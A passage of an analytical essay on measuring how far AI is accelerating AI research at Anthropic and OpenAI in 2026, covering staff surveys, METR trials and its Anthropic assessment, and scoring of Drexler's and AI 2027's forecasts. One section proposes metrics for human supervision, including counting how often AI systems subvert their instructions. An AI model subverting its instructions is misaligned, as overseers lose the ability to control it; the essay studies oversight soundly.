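The easiest method is to ask researchers how much more they get done with AI. In April 2026, Anthropic informally polled its technical staff about Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, and the average answer was about four times as much. The 130 respondents were volunteers, and they chose from fixed options after reading an example in which the gain was 1.25 times.

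Taken literally, the answer would mean a researcher uplift of 4, as if people did everything at work four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a gain that large very unlikely.

When asked how much AI helps them, people may report the gain on the tasks where they use it most. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and the value of people's work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median gains in value were only 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt even these smaller numbers.

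Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, and cited a staff survey as evidence. METR reviewed the report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Too few people had answered, the response options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations.

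The review also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. A survey that asks only whether AI can replace a researcher would miss that speedup.

Repeated surveys may still reveal a trend. If people exaggerate by the same factor every time, the growth in their answers is accurate even though each answer is too high. According to Cotra, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a gain of about 12 times by November, three times the April figure. But the models, the questions and the people answering may all have changed, so the comparison is rough.

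### Timing developers with and without AI

A randomised trial can measure AI's effect without relying on people's impressions. In METR's trial of early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%.

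The trial used models from early 2025, so the slowdown it found is out of date. The developers' mistaken beliefs about AI's effect on their work are more relevant today, because surveys still depend on the same kind of judgement. In METR's May 2026 survey, respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. They were different people doing different work, but the trial is a good reason to treat their estimate with caution.

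By February 2026, METR had new data on how AI affects the time developers take to complete tasks. Developers who returned from METR's first trial took about 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took about 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). These estimates probably understate the time saved, since 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

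Suppose AI halves the time needed for half of all tasks and makes no difference to the rest, saving 25% of the time overall. If developers hold back from the trial half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will measure a saving of only 17%. This bias is likely to grow, because the more useful AI becomes, the harder it is to find people who will work without it.

A trial that measures only time can also miss differences in quality. METR (2025) had an AI agent attempt a few of the tasks from the first trial, and the agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed manual review.

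### Counting what agents do

OpenAI publishes data on its own researchers' use of AI. In its report of 6 September 2026, it calculated that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

This ratio measures activity, and its meaning depends on how much an agent's hour is worth. If it is worth $v$ hours of a researcher's time, and people's own hours are as productive as before, total research labour has grown by a factor of

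$$1 + 3.1v$$

With $v = 0.2$ the factor is 1.6, and with $v = 1$ it is 4.1. A tenfold increase would require every agent-hour to be worth almost three human hours. That is conceivable, because agents write code much faster than people do, but we can't tell from the usage figures whether $v$ is closer to 0.2 or 3.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and to judge whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But a person had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which would make the success rates too high if those tasks failed more often than the rest.

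By August, agents were doing more of every kind of work, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of their output. One of the more convincing signs that their help was useful, though an indirect one, is that fewer people came to office hours for broken experiments. Several teams that held these sessions for colleagues saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI knew of no other staffed support channel that had taken on the questions.

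Based on these measurements, OpenAI declared that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September. Fortune (2026) noted that the company was judging this by its own metrics. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, so the goal allowed frequent human intervention and didn't require the system to choose what to work on.

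The rise in success rates is hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and their choices change. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and researchers give them three easy tasks for every hard one. The overall success rate is 65%. If the agents improve to 90% and 40%, and researchers respond by giving them as many hard tasks as easy ones, the rate is still 65%. Sorting tasks by length helps, but two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Success rates can also overstate the improvement, if researchers learn which three-hour tasks agents do well and stop giving them the others.

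We would learn more about what agents contribute if a company had to switch them off for a few weeks and measured the change in its researchers' output. OpenAI came close to such an experiment by accident, but with compute instead of agents. On 7 August it restricted work on its new Astra model to more secure computers for safety reasons. Over the following week, the number of processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Total compute use hardly changed even though one major project had slowed sharply, so it is a poor guide to whether research is slowing.

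### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published the most thorough measurement so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

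In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared. The list includes data on pre-training, reinforcement learning and training compute; benchmark scores for internal models; analyses of how much AI speeds up work; and forecasts of a future model's results. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

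METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of the published assessment because Anthropic could remove any non-public information. Anthropic said the confidential details could have sped up other AI developers. This is plausible because the best evidence about what speeds up research is also the most useful to competitors. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers who trust METR can't tell whether they would have interpreted it the same way.

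The main public evidence comes from scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

| Measure | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
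| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is wide because there are many ways to fit a line to a few models. In Anthropic's own analysis in April, the result varied with when the company assumed growth had changed. If the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it came one model later, with Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3, but this estimate depended almost entirely on Mythos Preview. By October, METR had several more models to include, which gave it a better basis for estimating the new rate.

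Mowshowitz reports that recent internal models raised the estimate further, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9. He also thinks the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at the old rate, but that the internal models rule this out. This matters for forecasting because a single jump brings future milestones forward by a few months, while a higher growth rate keeps bringing them forward.

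The result of 1.4 with all developers included is harder to dismiss. It would mean that a year now contains about five months of extra progress instead of eleven. METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR's overall judgement of a factor of about 2 applies only to well-specified tasks and is relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. News reports tended to omit these qualifications. An Associated Press story published by Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), states that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. Newsroom America says AI may be accelerating Anthropic's progress by a factor of two, which credits AI with the whole acceleration. METR guessed that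 AI caused most of it, perhaps 80%.

### Separating AI from everything else

To find AI's share, METR had to consider what else could have made the index rise faster. METR had data on the compute used in training runs and was confident that faster growth in it did not explain the acceleration, but extra compute for experiments could still have contributed. Hiring could also matter, and METR reviewed data on headcount. Cotra assumes that the human workforce has kept growing at roughly its old rate, in which case hiring can't explain the acceleration.

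AI's contribution to new training methods is much harder to isolate, because someone has to work out who or what discovered them. Anthropic tried to do this in April for Mythos Preview by interviewing the people behind the advances. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant AI help. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public.

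New methods have clearly produced a burst of progress before. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that began around the time of the first reasoning models, when developers increased reinforcement learning, used more compute to answer each question and trained models to reason step by step, all within a few months. But progress didn't accelerate on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit code and no outside tools. An index can therefore rise faster for some time because people have found a good method, especially if the method suits the tasks in the index.

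METR accepted that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Its 80% estimate refers to the current acceleration. For both to be right, the boost from those other factors must have faded while AI's contribution grew enough to keep progress fast. This could easily have happened, since new methods give diminishing returns and Anthropic's models improved a great deal over the year. But a year of index scores can't show that it did, and METR's main reasons for thinking so are redacted.

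Even complete data doesn't always give a single correct percentage for AI's contribution. Suppose AI alone would make progress twice as fast, extra compute alone would make it 1.5 times as fast, and together they make it three times as fast. If we count AI first, it raises the speed from 1 to 2, which is 50% of the total increase. If we count compute first, AI raises the speed from 1.5 to 3, which is 75% of the increase. AI's share depends on the order because the two effects multiply.

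One common solution is to divide the logarithm of the acceleration among its causes. If progress is $a$ times as fast and AI's share is $s$, AI alone accounts for a factor of $a^s$.

| Overall acceleration | AI's factor if its share is 80% | AI's factor if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| 1.4 | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 1.73 |

The third row gives the factor of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used to revise their forecasts. If we use the all-developer estimate and give AI only half the credit, the factor is 1.18, which would barely change a forecast.

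Cotra checked the estimate from a different direction, by asking how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall rate of progress. If training compute accounted for a share $c$ of earlier progress and has continued to grow at the same rate, software progress must have sped up by a factor $x$ such that

$$2 = c + (1-c)x$$

With $c$ at a third, $x$ is 2.5, and with $c$ at a half, it is 3. If software progress depends equally on labour and experiment compute, labour must have risen by a factor of $x^2$, or about 6 to 9. Cotra widens this range to 4 to 9 to allow for some uncertainty about the doubling and AI's share. Cotra then raises the current figure to perhaps 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that this closely matches the staff's own estimate of 12.

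The agreement would be more convincing if staff estimates were more reliable. Kwa used the growth in Anthropic's code to estimate a gain of about 2.5 for the second quarter of 2026. In the same equations, a gain of 2.5 makes software progress 1.6 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. That is close to the all-developer result and just within the range that METR said wouldn't surprise it. Kwa's estimate doesn't refute Cotra's, because AI improved between the spring and October and Kwa counted only help with coding. Still, the published evidence fits two estimates of AI's help that differ fourfold.

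There is good evidence that scores for Anthropic's models have been rising faster, and that larger training runs aren't the reason. The claim that AI is the main cause rests more on the judgement of METR's staff. Their judgement deserves considerable weight because they saw much more than anyone else outside the company and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, but METR calls it substantially uncertain.

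### How close to a factor of two?

The exact size of the acceleration matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold if its overall progress is at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automation plausibly explains the increase.

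In August, Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same risk report, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

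Anthropic's public statement accurately described its central estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to the threshold. The interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically meaningful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

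By November, Anthropic had stated in the documents for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it. The definition of the threshold leaves some room for disagreement. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was higher than METR's average, the ratio under the policy's definition is lower than the one METR calculated.

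Outside critics mostly accepted METR's conclusion but objected to how little they could check. Brinsa complained that the public had received the conclusion without the evidence. Even Cotra, who works at METR, wrote about the assessment without having seen the unredacted version. Mowshowitz supported a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company, though he preferred a redacted report to none. He was also surprised that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, since Anthropic had estimated six weeks earlier that work was speeding up by a factor of at least 1.5. Lorica considered the central finding significant despite the limitations, but doubted that evidence from tasks with clear answers applies well to more complex work.

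The same problem arose with the February report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. An outside assessment is better than a company's summary of its own data, but it lets only one more organisation see the evidence.

### What companies could report

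Companies could publish some useful figures without giving away research secrets. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes fourteen metrics for companies, governments and independent organisations to track. It argues for collecting several metrics with different weaknesses because no single one is reliable. The table lists the metrics most relevant to AI's contribution and the question each could help answer.

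| Metric | Question it could help to answer |
|---|---|
| Trials comparing people with and without AI | Does AI cause the gain on a given task? |
| Researcher headcount | Could hiring explain faster progress? |
| Distribution of compute | Did experiments get more compute, or did AI researchers use it? |
| Capital share of research spending | Is spending shifting from people to computers? |
| Researchers' use of time | Which tasks now hold research up? |
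| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Do people still choose what to work on? |

Chan and colleagues consider headcount, compute and capital share relatively easy for companies to track, while trials take much more effort. Independent organisations could already estimate headcount and compute from public sources. A sensible first step would be for companies to publish their headcount and how they divide their compute every quarter, alongside their capability scores. Outsiders could then test, at least roughly, the explanations that METR considered for Anthropic, and do the same for other companies.

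Other metrics concern whether people can still supervise research as AI takes it over. Companies could record how often AI systems subvert their instructions, list what the systems have permission to do, and later count the errors human reviewers missed. Chan and colleagues also want companies to measure safety research separately, because AI might speed it up less than capabilities research, and an overall index wouldn't show the difference.

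For commercially sensitive figures, they suggest confidential reporting to governments, which might then publish totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect individual companies but could mislead forecasters, because a change in companies' shares of the total can look like an acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and the total sped up largely because Anthropic had become a bigger part of it.

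## Testing the 2019 predictions about how AI would develop

*Reframing Superintelligence* appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, an early predecessor of ChatGPT. Nearly eight years later, we can compare five of Drexler's main claims with what happened.

| Claim in 2019 | Record to December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual automation of AI research leads the way to general AI | Automation has been gradual, but general models came first | Right about the manner, wrong about the order |
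| People go on defining tasks and search spaces "for some time to come" | People still choose the problems and design most evaluators, but AI builds many training tasks | Mostly right so far |
| Many systems and people contribute to improvement, with no central self-improver | Many people and tools contribute, but they rely on a few general models | Partly right |
| Specialised services come before general agents | General models provide many of the new services | Wrong about specialisation, undecided about superhuman agents |
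| Development stays separate from use | Released models usually have fixed weights, but they also help to build their successors | Half right |

### Gradual automation by an unexpected route

AI has been taking over AI research gradually, as Drexler expected. Anthropic says it is handing a growing share of its development work to AI, but that no AI can yet design and build its own successor without help.

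Drexler also expected people's work to shift from technical implementation to describing tasks and judging results. This is close to what happened at Mirendil, where agents did nearly all the coding and one researcher set the direction and checked the results. I think this was his best prediction, because it wasn't obvious in 2019. The automated searches he cited chose settings, update rules and network designs, while people wrote the code around them.

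He was less successful at predicting which tools would matter. He thought even narrow automated search could greatly speed up the testing of human ideas. Architecture search turned out to add little, and general language models that can write code changed researchers' daily work instead.

Drexler's prediction that several things would depend on human insight "for some time to come" has held up unevenly. Task construction has changed most. By 2025, DeepSeek's agents were writing training tasks and the programs to check them, with people specifying only the category. Program search has also removed most of the limits people used to set on the search space. But people designed AdamW and Muon, the optimisers used to train the K2 Team's largest model and Kimi K2. The prediction has survived so far, but it deserves only modest credit because few people in 2019 expected anything else.

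### One search, many services

The largest surprise was that a single training run could produce so many services at once. Drexler expected diminishing returns from extending one system across the full range of human knowledge, and he struggled to see what it would mean for a single system to generalise so widely. He also thought it would be surprising if one network architecture were the best for choosing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French.

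The mathematics of text prediction shows how one objective can cover many tasks. Ott and colleagues trained their translator to predict each piece of a German sentence $y$ from the English sentence $x$ and the German so far. A language model instead predicts each piece of a document from everything before it. Suppose a web page contains $x$, then the words "in German", then $y$. The part of the language model's loss that covers $y$ is

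$$-\sum_t \log p_w(y_t \mid x, \text{“in German”}, y_{<t})$$

This is the same translation loss, with two extra words to condition on. Other pages contain questions followed by answers, or articles followed by summaries, so training on all of them covers many tasks without anyone defining each one.

GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU on English–French translation, while Ott and colleagues' dedicated system had scored 43.2 on the same test set. The much larger GPT-3 narrowed the gap in 2020, scoring 32.6 after seeing a few example translations in its prompt. A forecaster in early 2019, who had only GPT-2's result, could reasonably have concluded that dedicated systems would keep outperforming general ones.

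Drexler's favourite example, a translation service with deep knowledge of other subjects, already pointed towards this outcome. He assumed that optimisation would focus all this knowledge on translation. But once a network has the knowledge, applying it to other tasks takes relatively little extra work, so a company has little reason to sell only translations.

Drexler was partly right about the division of labour. He cited a 2017 translation system containing thousands of small networks, called experts, which came to specialise in different aspects of language without anyone assigning them roles. Large models now do something similar, and the K2 Team's model uses about 6% of its weights for any one token. But this specialisation arises during training, inside one network. The K2 Team also trained separate copies for search, tool use and other skills, then merged them into a single model.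 This is closer to what Ngo and Shah expected in 2019 than to a collection of separately built services.

The order of events matters most for forecasting. In Drexler's account, general ability comes from automating the development of new services. Instead, people built general models while AI was doing very little of the research, and those models then made it possible to automate much more of it. A forecaster who relied on rising research automation as the signal would have had no warning of GPT-3 or GPT-4.

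Research automation was therefore a poor leading indicator of the most important advance since 2019, and of the burst of progress from reasoning models, which came largely from new training methods. It may be a better indicator from now on. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, but automation and capability have risen together there, so it is hard to say which came first.

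### What shared costs do to the forecast

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, revised Drexler's model to account for foundation models. The original had suggested to him, perhaps unintentionally, that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, starting with the cheapest. In this picture, automation would spread slowly until it covered enough of AI research to speed itself up.

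Barnett argued that training from scratch is far too wasteful once a good model needs around $10^{25}$ calculations. Developers can instead pay for general ability once and adapt it to each task. If the shared model costs $F$ and each adaptation costs $c$, automating $N$ tasks costs

$$F + cN$$

In his illustration, automating any one task from scratch costs \$1 trillion. Developers could instead build a general model for \$999 billion and adapt it to each task for \$1 billion. The first task costs the same either way. Developers with \$998 billion couldn't automate any tasks, but with \$1.1 trillion they could automate one from scratch or 101 with the general model.

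A forecast that counts automated tasks has a serious problem, because the count doesn't show how much work remains. Having automated 10% of the tasks suggests that a lot of work remains if each task has to be automated separately, but the other 90% might follow quickly if the tasks share most of that work. The count could also stay near zero until shortly before it rises steeply.

The numbers are deliberately extreme, and Barnett acknowledged that general ability comes in degrees. He guessed that going from automating a few valuable tasks to automating almost everything people do would take 5 to 10 orders of magnitude more training compute. If software improvements count towards this increase, and effective compute grows 13-fold a year as in Kwa's model, the transition would take about four and a half to nine years, which is much faster than a separate research effort for every task but not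 sudden.

AI progress since 2023 has been more gradual than in Barnett's illustration. METR's time horizon grew from a few minutes for GPT-4 to 27 hours over more than three years. The adaptation cost $c$ also varies widely between tasks. Reinforcement learning keeps it fairly low for tasks that a program can score, but the models that led Epoch AI's index still fell short of its standard for employees. Examining individual tasks is therefore still useful for finding where $c$ is high, even though the number of tasks already automated is a poor guide to how soon the rest will be.

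Barnett still expected some specialisation, because large general models are expensive to run. A company that needs only translation can compress a general model into a smaller one that still translates acceptably, whereas an AI chief executive might need as much breadth as possible. On this view, specialised services are made from general models, so they tend to arrive after them.

### One system or millions?

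Barnett gave Drexler credit for predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system acting as a unified entity. One critic replied that the opposite had happened, because copies of ChatGPT share the same weights and knowledge from training, have much the same values, and all change together in an upgrade. The critic saw three big laboratories with three big foundation models, and no sign of the modular world Drexler had described, in which developers combine many separately built services.

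Barnett agreed that the identical copies were evidence against Drexler's predictions, but denied that they formed a unified entity, because GPT-4 was a bounded service whose copies didn't coordinate in pursuit of long-term goals. The critic attributed this to business strategy and expected companies to move towards agents. Companies have since done so, although they still sell agents mostly for bounded tasks.

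Both of them had a point, because they were counting different things. There are many running copies but few distinct models. In research, the number of copies determines how much work AI can do at once, while the number of distinct models affects how varied the ideas and the checking will be. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of missing a flaw in an experiment. Ten reviewers with independent blind spots would all miss it about once in ten million cases, but ten copies with exactly the same blind spots would all miss it 20% of the time. Real copies fall somewhere in between because they can work from different prompts. Another participant had noticed that GPT-4 could spot rule-breaking in its own output when given the text in a fresh session.

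The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecasts that each frontier laboratory's effective workforce will grow to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI. That would fit Drexler's claim that improvement involves many workers, though it would not give each laboratory hundreds of thousands of independent researchers.

Drexler did better on how AI would improve itself. The critic preferred a scenario that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had sketched in 2017, in which parts of a system modify themselves during training and an agent emerges inside it. Barnett, like Drexler, expected AI to help human researchers, who would gradually become unnecessary. So far, the published evidence from AI companies fits this second scenario much better.

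### Fixed weights, but not separate tools

Drexler's separation of development from use combined two ideas that have fared differently. One was that a system would not change while in use, and that its developers would improve it centrally using experience from many copies. Companies still work largely this way. Agents can now keep notes and sometimes rewrite their own software, but the model's weights usually stay the same until the developer releases a new version.

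Drexler also thought that finished products, such as systems for translation or aerospace design, would not need the ability to develop AI. But Claude, which Anthropic sells to customers for all kinds of work, also writes most of the company's code. Each improvement to the product can therefore improve the research tool. The feedback loop doesn't require a separate project to build AI researchers, so it is easier to start than Drexler's account implied.

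### Drexler's own verdict

In 2023, Drexler reviewed most of his 2019 report. He concluded that its abstract model fitted events quite well, but that language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. He admitted that he had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services. Language models led him to think that general agentic systems might be possible to build more directly than he had expected, and he now considered their development likely. He thought language models significantly weakened, but did not quite defeat, his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services.

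He argued in his defence that general ability makes specialisation easier. Developers adapt one model to many roles with extra training or a prompt, and the adapted model is often cheaper and more reliable than the original. This is true, but it reverses his earlier account of how general ability would arise.

Drexler has since defended the framework more firmly. In June 2025, he wrote in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". If so, a general model counts as one more specialist, and it is hard to see what kind of AI system would be evidence against the framework.

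His essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* makes a better case. Researchers once worked out gradients by hand for each family of models. Software such as Theano automated the calculation, making new networks much easier to try and helping start the deep-learning boom. The essay presents current AI tools as a continuation of this process, with people still connecting most of the parts. It also grants that language models have brought "a more integrated kind of generality" that can fill humanlike roles, such as understanding a request or reviewing results.

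In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, written around the start of 2026, Drexler says that AI has kept moving in the direction he anticipated, citing systems that combine several components and agents organised around particular tasks. Such systems are common, but one component often matters far more than the others. In Prime Intellect's NanoGPT runs, for example, the choice of model seemed to matter much more than the agent software around it. A collection of services whose ability comes mostly from one general model isn't quite what Drexler described in 2019.

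The same essay says that the work "is not an exercise in prediction". A sympathetic guide, *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, similarly says that he is trying to show what people could build, without quite predicting or prescribing it. In the comments, a participant in the original debate complains that Drexler ignored important questions when others raised them. It's reasonable not to treat his recent essays as predictions, but the 2019 report repeatedly told readers what "we can expect", so it's fair to check whether it happened.

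### Which claims could have failed?

Some of the 2019 claims were consistent with almost any outcome. Drexler said that research automation was compatible with either strong or weak centralisation, so the dominance of a few companies neither supports nor refutes him. His claim that automation would probably increase the advantage of large companies with their own tools was easier to prove wrong, and it looks right so far.

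Later in 2019, a forum discussion tried to identify the boldest predictions that Drexler's model made for the next ten years. One participant guessed that Drexler would put the chance of AI research moving away from deep learning and reinforcement learning at 15%, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which saw more need for fundamental insights, would put it at 25%. These numbers are too close to help much in choosing between the two views. If the field keeps to deep learning for the whole decade, someone who began undecided should move only from 50% to 53% in Drexler's favour. Another participant found it hard to derive any near-term predictions from the rival view.

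Under another test in the discussion, investment should soon move to laboratories focused on applications if general-purpose research stopped producing impressive results and specialised applications became more profitable. General-purpose research kept producing impressive results, so the condition was never met. This is evidence against a forecast based on specialised systems, but it doesn't show that superhuman agents will arrive before AI can do most jobs.

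Richard Ngo proposed a much better test of that order, based on a list of cognitively difficult jobs such as lawyer, doctor, engineer, scientist and chief executive. A job would count as automatable if a public AI service let an equally skilled person do it just as well in less than a quarter of the time a specialist used to need, or let someone with little training do it in about the specialist's old time. Ngo predicted that over 75% of the jobs would be automatable within 75% of the time until a single superhuman AGI existed.

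One participant asked why the deadline was a proportion. If most jobs became automatable after a year and a half and the agent arrived after two, the prediction would come true without being very striking. Ngo replied that the period began in 2019, and that a fixed number of years would mostly test people's views about when AGI would arrive. If AGI arrives in year $T$, counting from the start of 2019, the deadline is

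$$2019 + 0.75\,(T - 2019)$$

| Superhuman AGI arrives at the start of | Deadline for 75% of the jobs | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | October 2025 | 2 years 3 months |
| 2031 | January 2028 | 3 years |
| 2039 | January 2034 | 5 years |

If superhuman AGI arrives before about the middle of 2029, the deadline for Ngo's prediction has already passed, and the prediction has very probably failed. A fourfold gain across a whole job is hard to reach because the parts that AI can't speed up must take less than a quarter of the original time. Even in METR's 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working only three times as fast, and people tend to overestimate such gains. Ngo's alternative criterion, that an untrained person can match a specialist, looks no easier to meet for most doctors or chief executives.

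Ngo used a proportion to keep the test separate from AGI timelines, but the result still depends on them. The AI Futures Project now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If superhuman AGI follows soon after, it will arrive before AI services can do most difficult jobs, contrary to Ngo's prediction and the order Drexler expected. If superhuman AGI takes until the late 2030s, Ngo and Drexler could both still be right.

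## Scoring forecasts that gave dates and numbers

Drexler gave almost no dates or amounts in 2019, so people can argue indefinitely about how accurate his forecasts have been. Later forecasters gave numbers, and some of their forecasts can now be checked.

Scoring a forecast requires a quantity that somebody will measure in a known way, a date on which to measure it, and the probability the forecaster gave. It also requires a simple forecast for comparison, because anyone can predict that AI will improve. This is usually a straight line through past results, though progress can be faster than the line predicts. Epoch AI detected the acceleration that came with reasoning models by checking how well a straight line and several other curves predicted data left out of the fit.

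### A worked example

Suppose a capability index stands at 150 in January and has been rising by 15 points a year, and forecasters are asked whether it will reach 170 by 31 December. The trend line ends the year at 165. If past results have scattered around the line in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the trend implies a 16% chance of reaching 170. A forecaster who expects faster progress says 40%.

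The Brier score, a standard measure of error for probabilities, is

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the index reaches 172, the forecaster scores 0.36 and the trend line 0.71. If it stops at 168, the forecaster scores 0.16 and the trend line 0.03.

If the forecaster is exactly right and such events happen 40% of the time, the trend line still scores better in three years out of five. Over many questions the forecaster does better, averaging 0.24 against the trend line's 0.30, but there are only a few good questions about AI research automation, and their answers tend to depend on one another.

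### AI 2027's first year

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which a fictional company automates its coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. A single story contains no probabilities, so it cannot be given a Brier score. The group considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but its median dates were somewhat later, so scoring the scenario as a claim that AGI would probably arrive by 2027 would misrepresent the group's forecast.

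The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of actual events with the schedule in the group's AI 2027 scenario. A pace of 1 means that events kept to the schedule, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

| Indicator | Scenario | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | About 0.2, comparing the gains |
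| 80% time horizon | Corrected trajectory | Almost exactly on it | 1.04 |
| 80% time horizon | Trajectory on the published graph | Below it | 0.66 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 | Behind |
| Growth in compute | Continued expansion | Mostly as predicted, perhaps except for the largest training run | Mostly on schedule |
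| Speed-up of software research | 1.9 by the end of 2026 | Little above the group's original starting estimate | Far behind |

The time horizon appears twice because the group had published a graph with an error. A grade of 1.04 is fair for the model behind the graph, but readers in April 2025 saw only the graph, so 0.66 is the better grade for the published forecast.

The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned compute, and those scored well. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The AI Futures Project instead averaged by category so that compute wouldn't dominate. That was sensible, since the group is mainly uncertain about what a given amount of compute can achieve.

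An earlier outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that events were running only about a month behind the scenario, because its predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. The scenario was published in early April, so events that should have taken five months had taken six. That is 0.83 times the predicted pace, and at that rate events forecast for two years out would happen nearly five months late.

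Most of the qualitative predictions held up, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. One exception was the leading company's advantage, which was three to nine months in the scenario. The AI Futures Project estimated that the real gap between the top American companies was at most two months.

At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group later shifted this period to mid-2028 to mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in compute and staff.

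### From behind schedule to ahead of it

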